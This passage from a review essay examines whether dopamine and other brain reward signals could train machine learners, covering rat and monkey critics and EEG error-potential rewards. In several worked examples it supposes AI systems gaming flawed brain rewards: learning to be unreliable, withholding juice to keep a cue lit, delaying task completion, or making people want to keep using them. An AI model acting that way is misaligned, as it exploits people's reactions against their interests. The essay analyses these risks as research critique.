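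### Errors about things other than value

Both kinds of diversity still fit a theory in which dopamine is about value. Several experiments suggest that some of it is not.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. They measured dopamine in two places with a fluorescent sensor. In the ventral striatum, dopamine rose with reward and fell when no reward came, as the usual theory predicts. In the tail of the striatum, further back, it rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the sensor, and the outcome made little difference.

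Movement alone does not explain this signal, because it shrank as the mice mastered the task, even after the researchers accounted for speed and turning angle. It was smaller when a mouse repeated its last choice for the same sound, and larger when white noise replaced the familiar sound. An unexpectedly large or small reward had no significant effect on it. Greenstreet and colleagues call it an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. When they stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum during a particular choice, mice became more inclined to make that choice. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum had no significant effect. The signal seems to build habits, so a machine trained on it would learn from how predictable the mouse's movements are.

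Taking the signal from the nucleus accumbens would not isolate value, because dopamine there also responds to neutral events. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in the accumbens correlated with prediction errors while rats learned which neutral cue follows which, before any cue had predicted reward. It later correlated with errors about reward as well. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) found that new, neutral stimuli evoke accumbens dopamine in mice, and that the response fades with familiarity. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* reports that midbrain dopamine neurons in rats and humans also respond when an expected reward changes into a different one of equal value. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine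 errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, conclude that dopamine errors act as a general teaching signal rather than a value signal.

The response to surprise is a more serious problem for a biological critic than the variety among neurons. With enough cells, a decoder could average out the neurons' optimism and pessimism, but removing surprise is much harder because surprise and value both raise the same signal. If a robot flashes an unfamiliar light at a rat, accumbens dopamine may rise although nothing good has happened, and a learner trained on that dopamine has a small incentive to flash more lights.

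### Learning backwards from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) presents the strongest challenge to the standard theory. The standard theory assumes that animals look forward from a cue and learn how often reward follows, whereas Jeong and colleagues think that animals look back from a reward and learn how often the cue came before it. These two frequencies can differ greatly. If food follows all 100 rings of a bell but also comes 900 times without the bell, then the bell always predicts food, but only a tenth of the food comes after a bell. In this account, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth learning.

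The group ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories make different predictions, measuring dopamine release in the accumbens core, where the standard theory has its best support. In the simplest test, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average. Under the standard theory, the first drops should produce the largest prediction errors because they are the most surprising. But the dopamine response grew with experience in every animal. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so a slowly acquired taste for sugar does not explain the growth.

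Other results supported the same conclusion. When the researchers lengthened the wait between a cue and its reward from 3 to 9 seconds, the mice learned the new delay, but the dopamine response to the cue did not change significantly. With a γ of 0.9 per second, the cue's value should have fallen by almost half. In another test, the researchers suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward. This should have prevented any learning about the first cue, but every mouse still learned.

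The predictions of temporal-difference learning depend on assumptions about the animal's states, which nobody can observe directly. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of states might fit all eleven results, but reply that a theory with unlimited freedom to choose its states is currently unfalsifiable. That is a fair objection and weakens the standard theory, but it doesn't show that the alternative is right.

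Qian and colleagues defended the standard theory with experiments in which they gave animals extra rewards outside the usual trials. These rewards weakened the association between the original cue and its reward more when they came without warning than when a different cue preceded them. The team took this as evidence for forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues in reply that two cues for the same reward may come to share a representation, in which case every cued reward would also support the original cue's association and protect it.

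*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) addresses the dispute by examining the circuit itself. It reports experiments in which one type of accumbens neuron was stimulated and the response of dopamine neurons was measured. The response closely matched γ times the new value, minus the old value, which is what δ equals when there is no reward. During long, steady stimulation, dopamine settled slightly below its baseline. The formula predicts this, because if V stays at 1 and γ is 0.9, γV − V is −0.1. So the circuit can perform the subtraction, regardless of how the animal as a whole learns.

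A newer result also supports the retrospective account. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that how much an animal learns from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. Over a fixed period, mice learned about as much whether they had few experiences or twenty times as many. Standard temporal-difference models that ignore the gap between trials cannot explain this, and neither could one extension that includes the gap. A modeller could still add a learning rate that depends on the gap, but temporal-difference theory does not require one.

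Both theories fit the classic experiments, including blocking, so the 1997 result does not decide between them. Their predictions differ most for rewards that arrive without warning, which an unpredictable machine would produce. If a robot gives a rat treats at random times, the standard theory predicts that the dopamine response to each treat will drop slightly as the rat gets used to the situation, while the retrospective theory predicts that it will rise. A designer who chose the wrong theory would therefore misinterpret a rise or fall in the response.

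### Broadcast signals and individual instructions

Dopamine spreads through a patch of tissue and gives all the neurons there much the same signal. Artificial networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates separately how each connection contributed to the error. Neuroscientists long doubted that living cells could calculate errors this precisely.

In February 2026, Mark Harnett's group at MIT reported evidence that different neurons can receive different teaching signals, in work described in the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*. The group connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a display and gave the mouse a sugary reward when some of these neurons became more active and the others less so. The mice learned to do this within a week. Because the experimenters had set the rule, they knew which way each neuron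 had to change. In the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, they found opposite signals arriving at the two sets of neurons. When they blocked these signals, the mice failed to learn.

Brains seem to have both broadcast and individual teaching signals, and a dopamine sensor detects only the broadcast kind. This is probably a minor loss for machine training, because an artificial learner needs an evaluation from outside but can work out its own individual corrections. A broadcast error may also be enough for a good deal of learning. Guan and colleagues built an agent in which each layer of the network predicts value and learns only from its own error, with no error passing between layers. On 14 standard tasks, including small Atari-style games and simulated physical control, it often did about as well as agents that use backpropagation. These tasks are all much simpler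 than training a large language model, so they don't show how far the method scales.

### Mice and software in the same maze

A learning algorithm and an animal can use the same error signal and still behave very differently. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) put eight thirsty mice in a hexagonal arena with obstacles and water as the goal. A robot chased the mice and blew air at them. A reinforcement learning agent did a simulated version of the task, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff of air.

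| | Mice | Standard agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 86% | About 80% | Not given |
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Runs with waiting at the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average steps per run | 14.04 | 7.09 | 13.89 |

The mice and the agent had similar success rates, but about 70% of the mice's paths followed the walls and none of the agent's did. Mice paused at the entrance to look around, while the agent went straight for the goal. Mice avoided the robot after a single puff of air, whereas the agent needed several.

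The agent's reward explains much of this behaviour, which Han and colleagues describe as a missing instinct for self-preservation. The penalty for a puff was the same size as the reward for water, so a short, risky route was a sensible choice. There is no reason to think that a mouse weighs the two equally. The modified agent supports this explanation, because both of its changes altered the agent's objective. One multiplied the weight of bad experiences by 200. The other was added to make the agent wait, and it penalised situations in which the agent's actions differed widely in value. This mildly supports using biological value signals, because a reading from the mouse might have included its fear of the robot without anyone having to guess the factor of 200.

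The researchers also let ChatGPT-4 control the simulated mouse, in fewer runs. It wrote that it was moving cautiously but then rushed in, much as the standard agent had. That model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

Some language models contain internal activity that resembles δ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B simple reinforcement learning problems in its prompt. They found internal features that closely matched temporal-difference errors, and changing those features altered the model's value estimates. This is good evidence that the model can compute the error, but poor evidence that it has a reward system like a rat's, because the rewards were numbers in the prompt and the error helped the model continue the text. Nothing in the experiment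 suggests that these features train the model or that the model acts to increase them.

### Wanting and liking

Experiments bear on Butlin's worry about whether pleasure and reward go together. The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure of a reward when it comes, from *wanting*, the pull of a reward or its cue on behaviour. The two usually occur together, but experimenters can separate them.

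Berridge measures liking by facial reactions. Rats and human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the striatum of rats, including the accumbens. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar reached their tongues. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for a sweet reward but show no more signs of liking it. Opioid drugs injected into small areas of the accumbens do increase those signs. People with addictions often describe a craving that grows while their enjoyment shrinks.

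The facial reactions may not measure felt pleasure. Rats still make them after surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem, so at least part of the reaction is a reflex. The reaction is still separate from wanting, because the rats without dopamine responded to the sugar but would not go and get it.

*Putting desire on a budget* (2012) contrasts learning theories, in which dopamine changes what an animal values, with the wanting theory, in which it changes how strongly existing values drive behaviour. In *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction*, Dudman tested part of this by stimulating dopamine neurons directly. Stimulation at the time of reward was enough to make an animal keep seeking the reward, as a teaching signal would, but stimulation in place of a cue did not work as a cue. This counts against the idea that a brief burst of dopamine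 is itself the wanting, although slower changes in dopamine could still affect motivation.

If Berridge is even roughly right, dopamine is a bad guide to what people enjoy. A slot machine makes people want to play again, even though many of them would rather not. An AI trained to raise dopamine could similarly learn to make people want to keep using it, whether or not they enjoy it.

### What a machine would learn from δ

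Suppose none of these problems existed and a sensor delivered a perfect δ from a brain watching a machine at work. A theorem partly settles whether the machine would learn the right thing by treating δ as its reward. Applying the theorem to living tissue relies on inferences from the algebra that no experiment has confirmed.

Start with a V that never changes. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied what happens when a designer adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state. They called this potential-based shaping and proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The error δ is the reward plus exactly this bonus, with V in the place of Φ. Adding up the discounted errors over an episode, each V that enters with a plus sign at one step leaves with a minus sign at the next, and almost everything cancels:

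δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − V(s₀)

This holds if V is 0 once the episode ends. The leftover term, V(s₀), depends only on where the machine starts, so it shifts every policy's score by the same amount.

For example, suppose a machine can take route A, which passes through a hallway and then brings a reward of 10, or route B, which brings 9.5 at once. With γ at 0.9, A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so B is better. Suppose the tissue assigns a value of 5 to the start and 2 to the hallway. On route A the errors are 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 and then 10 − 2 = 8, for a discounted total of −3.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 4. On route B the only error is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. Both scores have dropped by 5, so B still wins by 0.5 even though the tissue's values are badly wrong. The reward r inside the error does matter, because the theorem preserves the policy that is best by the animal's rewards, and those may be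 the wrong ones.

Suppose V is correct for the machine's current policy because the animal has watched the machine long enough to know what to expect. The average of δ for an action is then the total reward expected after that action minus the total expected on average. This difference is the action's advantage, which is the signal an actor needs from a critic. For example, suppose that at a junction the machine goes left three times in four, for a total reward of 4, and right one time in four, for a total of 8. V is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. Going left gives an error of −1 and going right gives +3, so the machine should go right more often.

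However, the average δ over the machine's own choices is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and it will be zero for any policy, good or bad, once V matches that policy's expected return. An engineer could use δ to improve a machine, but not to check whether it is any good or to compare it with another.

Neither result holds for real tissue. The cancellation requires the learner and the tissue to have the same discount factor γ. If the learner's is 0.99 and the tissue's is 0.9, the machine receives a penalty of 0.09 times the value of each state it enters along the way, which discourages it from entering promising states. A brain with many discount rates cannot match a single γ anyway.

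A changing V causes a different problem. Suppose the machine enters a room that the animal values at 5, and the animal's estimate drops to 2 while the machine is there. The machine gains 5 on arrival but loses only 2 on leaving, so it keeps some reward for raising an estimate that later fell. Dopamine neurons would prevent this if they registered the drop itself as a negative error, but whether they do depends on biological details that are still disputed.

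The last problem is that dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so their rate can rise severalfold but cannot fall below zero. Their firing may therefore understate large disappointments. It is unclear how much this matters. Jeong and colleagues note that responses to bad surprises appear weaker than responses to good surprises of the same size, and that their theory predicts this even without a lower limit on firing. In the data of Dabney and colleagues, firing changed about as steeply, on average, with the size of bad surprises as with the size of good ones.

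Where there is a floor on errors, it can reverse a choice. If no error can go below −1, the −3.2 on route A becomes −1, the route's total rises from 4 to 6.2, and the machine chooses it over route B. The floor also raises the average error of a gamble with even odds of +3 and −3 from 0 to +1, so the machine learns to take the gamble.

An AI trained on these prediction errors could also learn to be unreliable. Suppose a robot brings someone tea, with tea counted as 1 and no tea as 0, and the person's expectation moves halfway towards the outcome each day. If the tea always comes, the expectation settles at 1 and the error at 0. If the tea comes on alternate days, the errors settle at about +0.67 and −0.67, which add up to zero. But if the sensor records any error below −0.2 as −0.2, while the person's expectation still falls by the full amount, the robot gains about 0.47 every two days by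 bringing tea on alternate days, and nothing by bringing it every day.

Using V as the reward to avoid these problems would be worse. The firing of accumbens neurons would supply roughly this signal. In the juice example, the light has a value of 1, and the value drops to 0 once the juice is gone. A machine that receives V at every step therefore does best by keeping the light on and withholding the juice. It could collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which approaches 10, as long as the monkey kept believing that juice was coming.

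## Animal reward circuits as the critic for a machine learner

The most complete attempt to train a machine on an animal's reward circuit involved one rat and one robot arm. Mahmoudi and Sanchez (2011), in *A Symbiotic Brain-Machine Interface through Value-Based Decision Making*, wanted a better way to control prosthetic limbs. Engineers often train a limb's controller by recording the brain during a movement and teaching the software to reproduce that movement. A paralysed person can't make the movement, so the software has nothing to copy. Mahmoudi and Sanchez proposed that the brain could instead continuously judge the limb's progress, and that the controller could learn from those judgements by trial and error.

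### The rat and the robot arm

The robot arm stood outside the rat's cage, behind a clear plastic wall, with a lever on each side. A light showed which lever the arm should press, and the rat got water when the arm reached it. On some training trials the arm went to the other lever, and the rat heard a tone and got no water. The researchers trained the rat until it linked the arm's movements with water. They then implanted electrodes in two regions and isolated 20 units in the motor cortex and 23 in the nucleus accumbens. (A unit is a source of electrical spikes that software attributes to a single neuron.)

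The actor was a small neural network that received the firing rates of the motor units, measured in 100-millisecond windows. It had 12 outputs, one for each direction the arm could move, and chose the direction with the highest output. It started with random settings, so its first choices were arbitrary. The critic was a separate network that turned the firing of the accumbens units into a single number.

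To find out whether the accumbens carried a usable signal, the researchers also recorded 66 units in three rats that pressed levers themselves. About 63% of the units changed their firing significantly as the rat approached a lever, but they did so in different ways. Some changed in the same way for both levers (46%), some fired more for one lever and less for the other (25%), and some responded to only one lever (39%). These reported shares add up to 110%, so they are hard to interpret. Because the units differed, a decoder had to learn what each one's activity meant. It could also mistake location for value, since a unit that responds only to the left lever may signal where the lever is rather than how good it is.

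### The error signal and the update

The design treats the accumbens as a source of value estimates. Expected reward should rise as the arm nears the right lever and fall as the arm moves away. The critic's task is to turn this slope into an error:

ε = γV(now) − V(one step earlier)

This is the prediction error δ without the reward term r. With the slope as the reward, an arm that hovers beside the lever earns nothing, or slightly less than nothing if γ is below 1, whereas it would keep earning reward if the reward were V itself. In their review, Girdler and colleagues swap the time steps of the two terms, which would make the error negative as expected reward rises. Mahmoudi and Sanchez describe a positive slope on the way to the goal, so the swap is probably a mistake.

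The error then changes the actor's weights for the chosen direction:

new weights = old weights + η × ε × Ψ

Here η is the learning rate and Ψ is the output of the actor's hidden layer, which summarises the current motor activity. Suppose Ψ is (1, 0.5) and the weights for "forward, right and up" are (0.2, 0.4), so that direction scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error of +1 changes the weights to (0.3, 0.45) and raises the score to 0.525. An error of −1 instead lowers the score to 0.275, and another direction may score highest the next time the same motor activity occurs. Depending on the error, the algorithm may also adjust the hidden layer.

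With real neurons, the critic was cruder than the formula for ε. The researchers labelled accumbens activity +1 if the arm was moving towards the known target and −1 if it was moving away, with no distinction between direct and slanting moves, and trained the critic to reproduce the labels. Like the Tufts decoder, the critic therefore learned the experimenters' definition of success. Training it required a known target, although the design was meant to spare the engineer from specifying the reward.

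### Simulated feedback and real feedback

The paper reports two sets of learning results, only one of which used real neurons. The other set came from simulations in which synthetic motor neurons steered an arm across a flat grid. Mahmoudi and Sanchez call the feedback in these simulations accumbens feedback, but it was calculated as the cosine of the angle between the arm's movement and the direct path to the target. It was 1 for a move straight at the target, 0.5 for a move 60 degrees off, and −1 for a move directly away.

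| | Simulation | Recordings from the rat |
|---|---|---|
| Motor input | Synthetic neurons, each tuned to one of four directions | 20 motor cortex units |
| Feedback | Computed from the movement angle | +1 or −1, decoded from 23 accumbens units |
| Wrong feedback | None | 28% of test steps |
| Task | Four targets, first one at a time and then mixed | One target, 12 directions |
| Result | 98% on the mixed targets, after a first 100 mixed trials at 40% | 100% after 16 of the 40 trials |

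The simulated actor learned the first three targets within 5, 8 and 22 trials. It reached the fourth in only 46% of the first 100 trials, then mastered it in the next 100. In another simulation, the researchers waited until the actor performed perfectly and then shuffled the preferred directions of all 12 synthetic neurons. Performance collapsed and later recovered fully. These results show that the actor can adapt to a new target or a changed brain if the feedback is flawless, but not whether an accumbens can supply such feedback.

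In the test with real neurons, the researchers fitted the critic on half of the rat's trials and tested it on the other half, where it marked 72% of steps correctly. Target and non-target trials were balanced in the training sessions, so guessing would probably have been right about half the time. The actor then learned from the critic's marks over 40 trials and reached the target every time from the 16th trial onwards. When the researchers replaced the critic's output with random values of +1 and −1, the actor reached the target only once.

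The comparison with random feedback is the strongest part of the experiment because it shows that the decoded signal was responsible for the learning. But the task was very easy. It had a single target, and the actor solved it mainly by raising the score of one direction, "forward, right and up". An actor that ignored the motor cortex and always moved that way would also have succeeded. The experiment therefore tests whether the critic's feedback can identify a good direction among 12, but provides little evidence about whether the rat was steering.

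Having a single target also makes the critic's success harder to interpret. If the right-hand lever is always correct, a unit that signals rightward arm movement is as useful to the critic as one that signals expected water. Random feedback performs badly in either case, so comparing the critic with it cannot show whether the critic relies on value or direction.

### Was the rat in the loop?

Mahmoudi and Sanchez call the test a full closed-loop experiment, and Girdler and colleagues list it as one. But Mahmoudi and Sanchez never say plainly that the learning actor moved the real arm while the rat watched. Several details fit a test on recorded trials better. They used half of one set of trials to fit the critic and the other half to train the actor. They call the test with random feedback a "surrogate analysis", a term that usually means reprocessing existing data. They also write of navigating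 the arm with accumbens activity that they had recorded at the same time as the motor activity.

In a live test, the rat's neurons would have reacted to what the actor had just done, whereas in a replay they would have reacted to the arm's movements in the original session. With a replay, the software would have needed to match each of the actor's moves with accumbens activity from a similar earlier move. Otherwise, good and bad moves would have received the same score. Mahmoudi and Sanchez describe no such matching. The experiment used real neural activity as a critic, but it is unclear whether the training loop included live tissue.

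### A critic in the motor cortex

The nucleus accumbens is awkward to record from because it is so deep. Electrodes had to go 7.5 millimetres into the rat's brain to reach it, compared with 1.6 millimetres for the motor cortex. A brain-machine interface usually has electrodes in the motor cortex already, so it would be convenient if they could also supply the critic.

Joseph Francis and his colleagues found that expected reward changes activity in monkeys' primary motor cortex during reaching movements, and also when the monkey only watches a cursor whose motion predicts reward or no reward (Marsh, Tarigoppula and colleagues, 2015, *Toward an Autonomous Brain Machine Interface*). This matters for a critic because a person judging a machine, or a paralysed person using one, may not be moving. Francis's group also tried to classify trials as rewarding or unrewarding from moment to moment.

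In *Near Perfect Neural Critic from Motor Cortical Activity*, An, Yadav and colleagues trained several such classifiers on one monkey's recordings. The best combination of features was the strength of slow voltage waves at each frequency and how closely individual spikes kept time with those waves. With these features, a classifier correctly identified a trial's reward value in 92% of cases when the monkey moved its arm and 97% when it watched. The researchers left training an interface with this critic to future work.

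That 97% is not comparable with the rat critic's 72%, because the two critics had different tasks. In the monkey experiment, a cue signaled whether a trial could earn a reward. A classifier can succeed by detecting the brain's response to that cue, without detecting how well the cursor is moving. Such a classifier would still output "rewarding" if the cue signaled a possible reward but the cursor then moved away from the target. The rat critic was less accurate, but the experimenters trained it on a harder task, detecting whether the arm was getting closer.

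*Reward Expectation Modulates Local Field Potentials, Spiking Activity and Spike-Field Coherence* (An, Yadav and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger experiment, with motor cortex recordings from four monkeys. Two reached for targets, and two squeezed a gripper to help a virtual robot carry an object. Each monkey also watched its task run automatically. A cue's colour indicated whether success would bring juice. In all four monkeys, slow waves at 8 to 14 cycles per second were stronger on trials without juice, during both movement and watching. No other frequency band showed a difference in every monkey and every task.

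The firing of individual units was less consistent. In one monkey that reached for targets, 36% of units fired more on juice trials in the 800 milliseconds after the cue. Around half a second after the outcome, the balance had reversed, and 20% fired more on trials without juice. In one of the gripping monkeys, firing was higher on juice trials throughout. A critic based on firing rates would therefore need to be fitted to each animal and each phase of the task. An and colleagues also acknowledge that motivation and attention may explain some of the differences. A monkey may care less when it knows no juice is coming, in which case a learner trained on that signal would be learning what keeps the monkey alert.

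Neuroscientists disagree about which reward signals the motor cortex carries. In a 2016 experiment, another group gave monkeys noisy hints about a target's location, so that their expectations of reward varied between trials. After trials without a reward, about 12% of neurons in the primary motor cortex and 28% in the neighbouring premotor cortex changed their firing. The change was unrelated to the reward prediction error, so it seemed to signal only that the reward was missing. Tarigoppula, Choi and colleagues instead report that activity in the primary motor cortex follows a temporal-difference learning process and encodes a value function.

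Both signals could exist in the same tissue, since the experiments used different tasks and some covered the period before the outcome while others covered the period after it. A signal of missing reward would work as a plain reward r and, unlike δ, would not shrink to zero as the animal learns what to expect. But it arrives after the trial has ended, and in a laboratory the computer that controls the juice already has that information. A value function would be more useful, because it could score individual moves before the outcome is known.

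Reading both movement and reward from one region creates another problem. Zhao, Hessburg and colleagues (2018), in *Paradigm Shift in Sensorimotor Control Research and Brain Machine Interface Control*, found that the level of reward changes how units in the motor cortex respond to movement. If a bigger reward changes the activity that accompanies the same reach, an actor may decode that change as a different intended movement. A critic may also decode a change in movement as a change in value. The rat experiment reduced this risk by reading movement and reward from separate regions, although the accumbens also links reward to movement.

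### What later systems used as their critic

Few researchers used a biological critic after the rat experiment. Of the 24 studies in the 2022 table by Girdler and colleagues, only three trained the decoder with feedback from a brain. They are the 2011 rat experiment, the 2014 experiment with the EEG-controlled hand stimulator, and a 2020 experiment on six rats. The other 21 computed the feedback or set it according to the task design.

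The 2020 experiment comes closest to a successor. Rats pressed a lever while electrodes recorded from the motor cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. A classifier estimated reward from the prefrontal activity, and a learner used the estimates to decode the motor activity. After 300 passes through the training data, the learner averaged an 87.5% success rate over recordings from several days. Girdler and colleagues classify this test as open-loop, meaning the rats controlled the lever themselves and the learner worked on recordings.

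Sanchez's own group kept the actor-critic design but changed the source of the feedback. In 2012 it recorded from the motor cortex and accumbens of a marmoset, a small monkey, as the animal controlled a robot arm. The average success rate was 90% in the first 50 trials of each session. According to the review's text, the accumbens signals did not supply the reward, although the table alone makes this look like a second accumbens critic.

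Pohlmeyer, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2014), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Provide Stable Brain-Machine Interface Control*, took on a practical problem, the loss or appearance of neurons in a recording over time. Two marmosets averaged 93% and 89% in live control of a robot arm over four sessions. The reward again did not come from the accumbens, so these good results support reinforcement learning as a way to train an interface, but they don't support using a brain as the critic. (The group also studied how a critic's accuracy limits the actor.)

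The review's table omits some work on biological critics. *Use of Frontal Lobe Hemodynamics as Reinforcement Signals to an Adaptive Controller* describes using near-infrared spectroscopy to search the prefrontal cortex for a "desirability" signal. The signal served as the reward for a learning controller, but only in a computer simulation.

Computed feedback is practical in a reaching task because the experimenter knows where the target is, so software can mark every move correctly and immediately. The rat critic got more than a quarter of its marks wrong. Girdler and colleagues add that it is still hard to decide what reward value a given pattern of accumbens activity should produce. A biological critic is worth the trouble only when nobody can specify the target, and the published experiments have mostly avoided such tasks.

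### What the rat was judging

The robot arm meant nothing to the rat until the researchers paired its movements with water, so the accumbens signal measured, at most, progress towards water. Nothing in the results suggests that the rat cared how the arm moved, whether it moved safely, or what it was for.

The experimenters also had to detect success without the rat's help, because their equipment delivered the water when the arm reached the target. To train a robot to stack plates in the same way, they would need to give the rat water after each good stack, so they would need another way to tell good stacks from bad ones. They could send that result directly to the robot. The rat could contribute by learning which events lead to water and using this to evaluate the early steps of a long task before the result was known. In reinforcement learning terms, the rat provides a learned value function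 for a reward that people chose. That could be useful, but artificial critics can learn value functions too.

A better test of whether an animal's own values can train a machine would make the rat's preferences conflict with the experimenters' labels. Researchers could fit the critic in sessions where each lever was the target equally often and plain water was the only reward. They could then put sugar water at the unlit lever, keep plain water at the lit one, and train a new actor from the critic's output while the rat watched. If the arm learned to choose the lever with sugar water, the accumbens would have supplied a preference that nobody had programmed. If the arm kept going to the lit lever, the critic had probably learned to detect the light or the direction of movement.

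## Human brain signals as feedback for artificial agents

Unlike the rat in the 2011 experiment, a person can be told in one sentence what a robot arm should do, and she may also judge the arm by her own goals. Electrodes on the scalp cannot record directly from her reward circuit, so most researchers use the error-related potential, the brain's electrical response to a mistake.

### From a scalp response to a reward

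Suppose a person in an EEG cap watches a robot arm carry a can to a marked spot, and the arm swings the wrong way. The software records when the movement began and extracts the next second or so of EEG. It filters out fast activity, because the error-related potential is a slow wave. A classifier estimates the probability p that the person has seen an error. It was trained on earlier recordings in which the experimenters knew which movements were wrong. A simple formula, such as 1 − p, converts p into a reward. If p is 0.8, the robot receives 0.2, and training makes the movement less likely than one that received a reward of 0.9.

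An error-related potential indicates that something went wrong, but not what the robot should have done, and it does not distinguish an adequate move from an excellent one. An untrained robot also makes mistakes most of the time, whereas the classifier that detects these potentials may have been trained on recordings in which mistakes were rare, so it may miss the reaction of someone who has stopped expecting the robot to succeed.

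### Gestures and grid games

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues in Bremen used the error-related potential as a robot's only reward (*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, 2017). A person made one of three hand gestures, and a robot arm moved left, right or forward. The robot had to learn which movement went with each gesture. It received 1 if a classifier found no error response in either of two overlapping stretches of EEG, and 0 otherwise. The software checked both stretches to avoid rewarding mistakes by accident.

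Seven people worked with a simulated arm and seven with a real one. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors it caught and the share of correct moves it recognized as correct, was 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one, compared with about 60% by chance. The simulated arm moved correctly 89% of the time and the real arm 92%. The simulated arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first.

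With the real arm, people chose their gestures freely, so no computer had a record of which movement they wanted, and the team had to check the results against video afterwards. This is one of the few experiments in which brain signals gave a learner a judgement that the software did not already have.

Before each session, however, Kim and colleagues trained the learner on another person's gestures with simulated perfect feedback so that it wouldn't begin with a run of mistakes. The real arm then made only 34 mistakes across all seven people. The classifier missed three of six mistakes for one person and three of seven for another, but the arm was still right about 90% of the time for both. Much of the mapping was therefore probably in place before the brain feedback began. One participant also taught a learner without this prior training, and its learning was stable.

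Watching every move of a program that learns slowly is tedious, so Xu, Agarwal and colleagues at Georgia Tech tried to reduce the burden on the person watching. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), they recorded EEG from five people watching a program play three simple games: moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg, and crossing a maze. They trained the EEG classifier on one game and used it on another, so they did not need to know the right moves in the new game.

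The people watched sample games before the learner began training. The researchers then fitted a reward function to the decoded reactions. They assumed that people approve of better moves more often, but not always, an assumption that limits the damage from any single wrong label. The learner received this fitted reward on top of the game's own reward for winning. Xu and colleagues report that it learned 2.25 times as fast, with 76% fewer queries to the person.

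This saving also limits the feedback, because the learner trains with a function fitted to past brain reactions rather than with a live brain. If the learner discovers a move that never came up in the sample games, its feedback on that move isn't based on anyone's reaction to it.

This research remains confined to laboratories. All 13 articles that met the criteria of the mini-review *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* were laboratory studies. The results with patients are more modest than the Bremen figures. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* reports that the actor in the EEG-controlled hand stimulator described earlier approached the accuracy of its critic, which was about 69% for people without an injury and 64% for people with a spinal cord injury.

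### A robot arm trained on replayed EEG

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes a more ambitious test with a continuous task, in which a simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. One version of the learner received only a *sparse* reward, for success and for avoiding collisions. Another received a *dense* reward, which also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path. A third received the sparse reward plus a weight times 1 − p, where p came from an EEG classifier. The table gives the results for the last third of training.

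| | Sparse reward | Sparse reward plus EEG | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0% | 39% | 54% |
| Path efficiency (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Deviation from the ideal path (lower is better) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The classifier was right about 70 to 90% of the time for most people, and the agent learned better even with some people whose signals were harder to classify. A noisy brain signal seemed to have replaced most of the work of designing a reward.

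The EEG in Kim and colleagues' experiment came from a 2019 dataset in which 12 people had watched a different robot, and the software replayed those recordings during training. The paper does not explain how the software matched an old recording to each new movement. If it played the recordings in order regardless of what the arm did, the reward was unrelated to the arm's behaviour and could not have taught it which movements were good. If it picked error recordings for bad movements, a program had already judged the movements, and the EEG added only the classifier's mistakes. The large gain over the sparse reward makes the second method more likely. Either way, the learner received no human judgement of this arm. The experiment would then show that a robot can learn from feedback as unreliable as decoded EEG, which is a useful but smaller result.

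The study compared the EEG reward only with the sparse and dense rewards. A control with shuffled recordings would have helped settle the matter, as random feedback did in the rat experiment.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a follow-up from the same university, used a similar task and the same dataset. It changed the reward from 1 − p to 0.5 − p, so that a probable error now brings a penalty. The change matters most if an episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds. Under the old formula, a robot that receives 0.8 for each step with p = 0.2 would lose all further rewards by finishing, which gives it an incentive to delay. The new formula reduces the reward for the same step to 0.3, which weakens that incentive but does not remove it.

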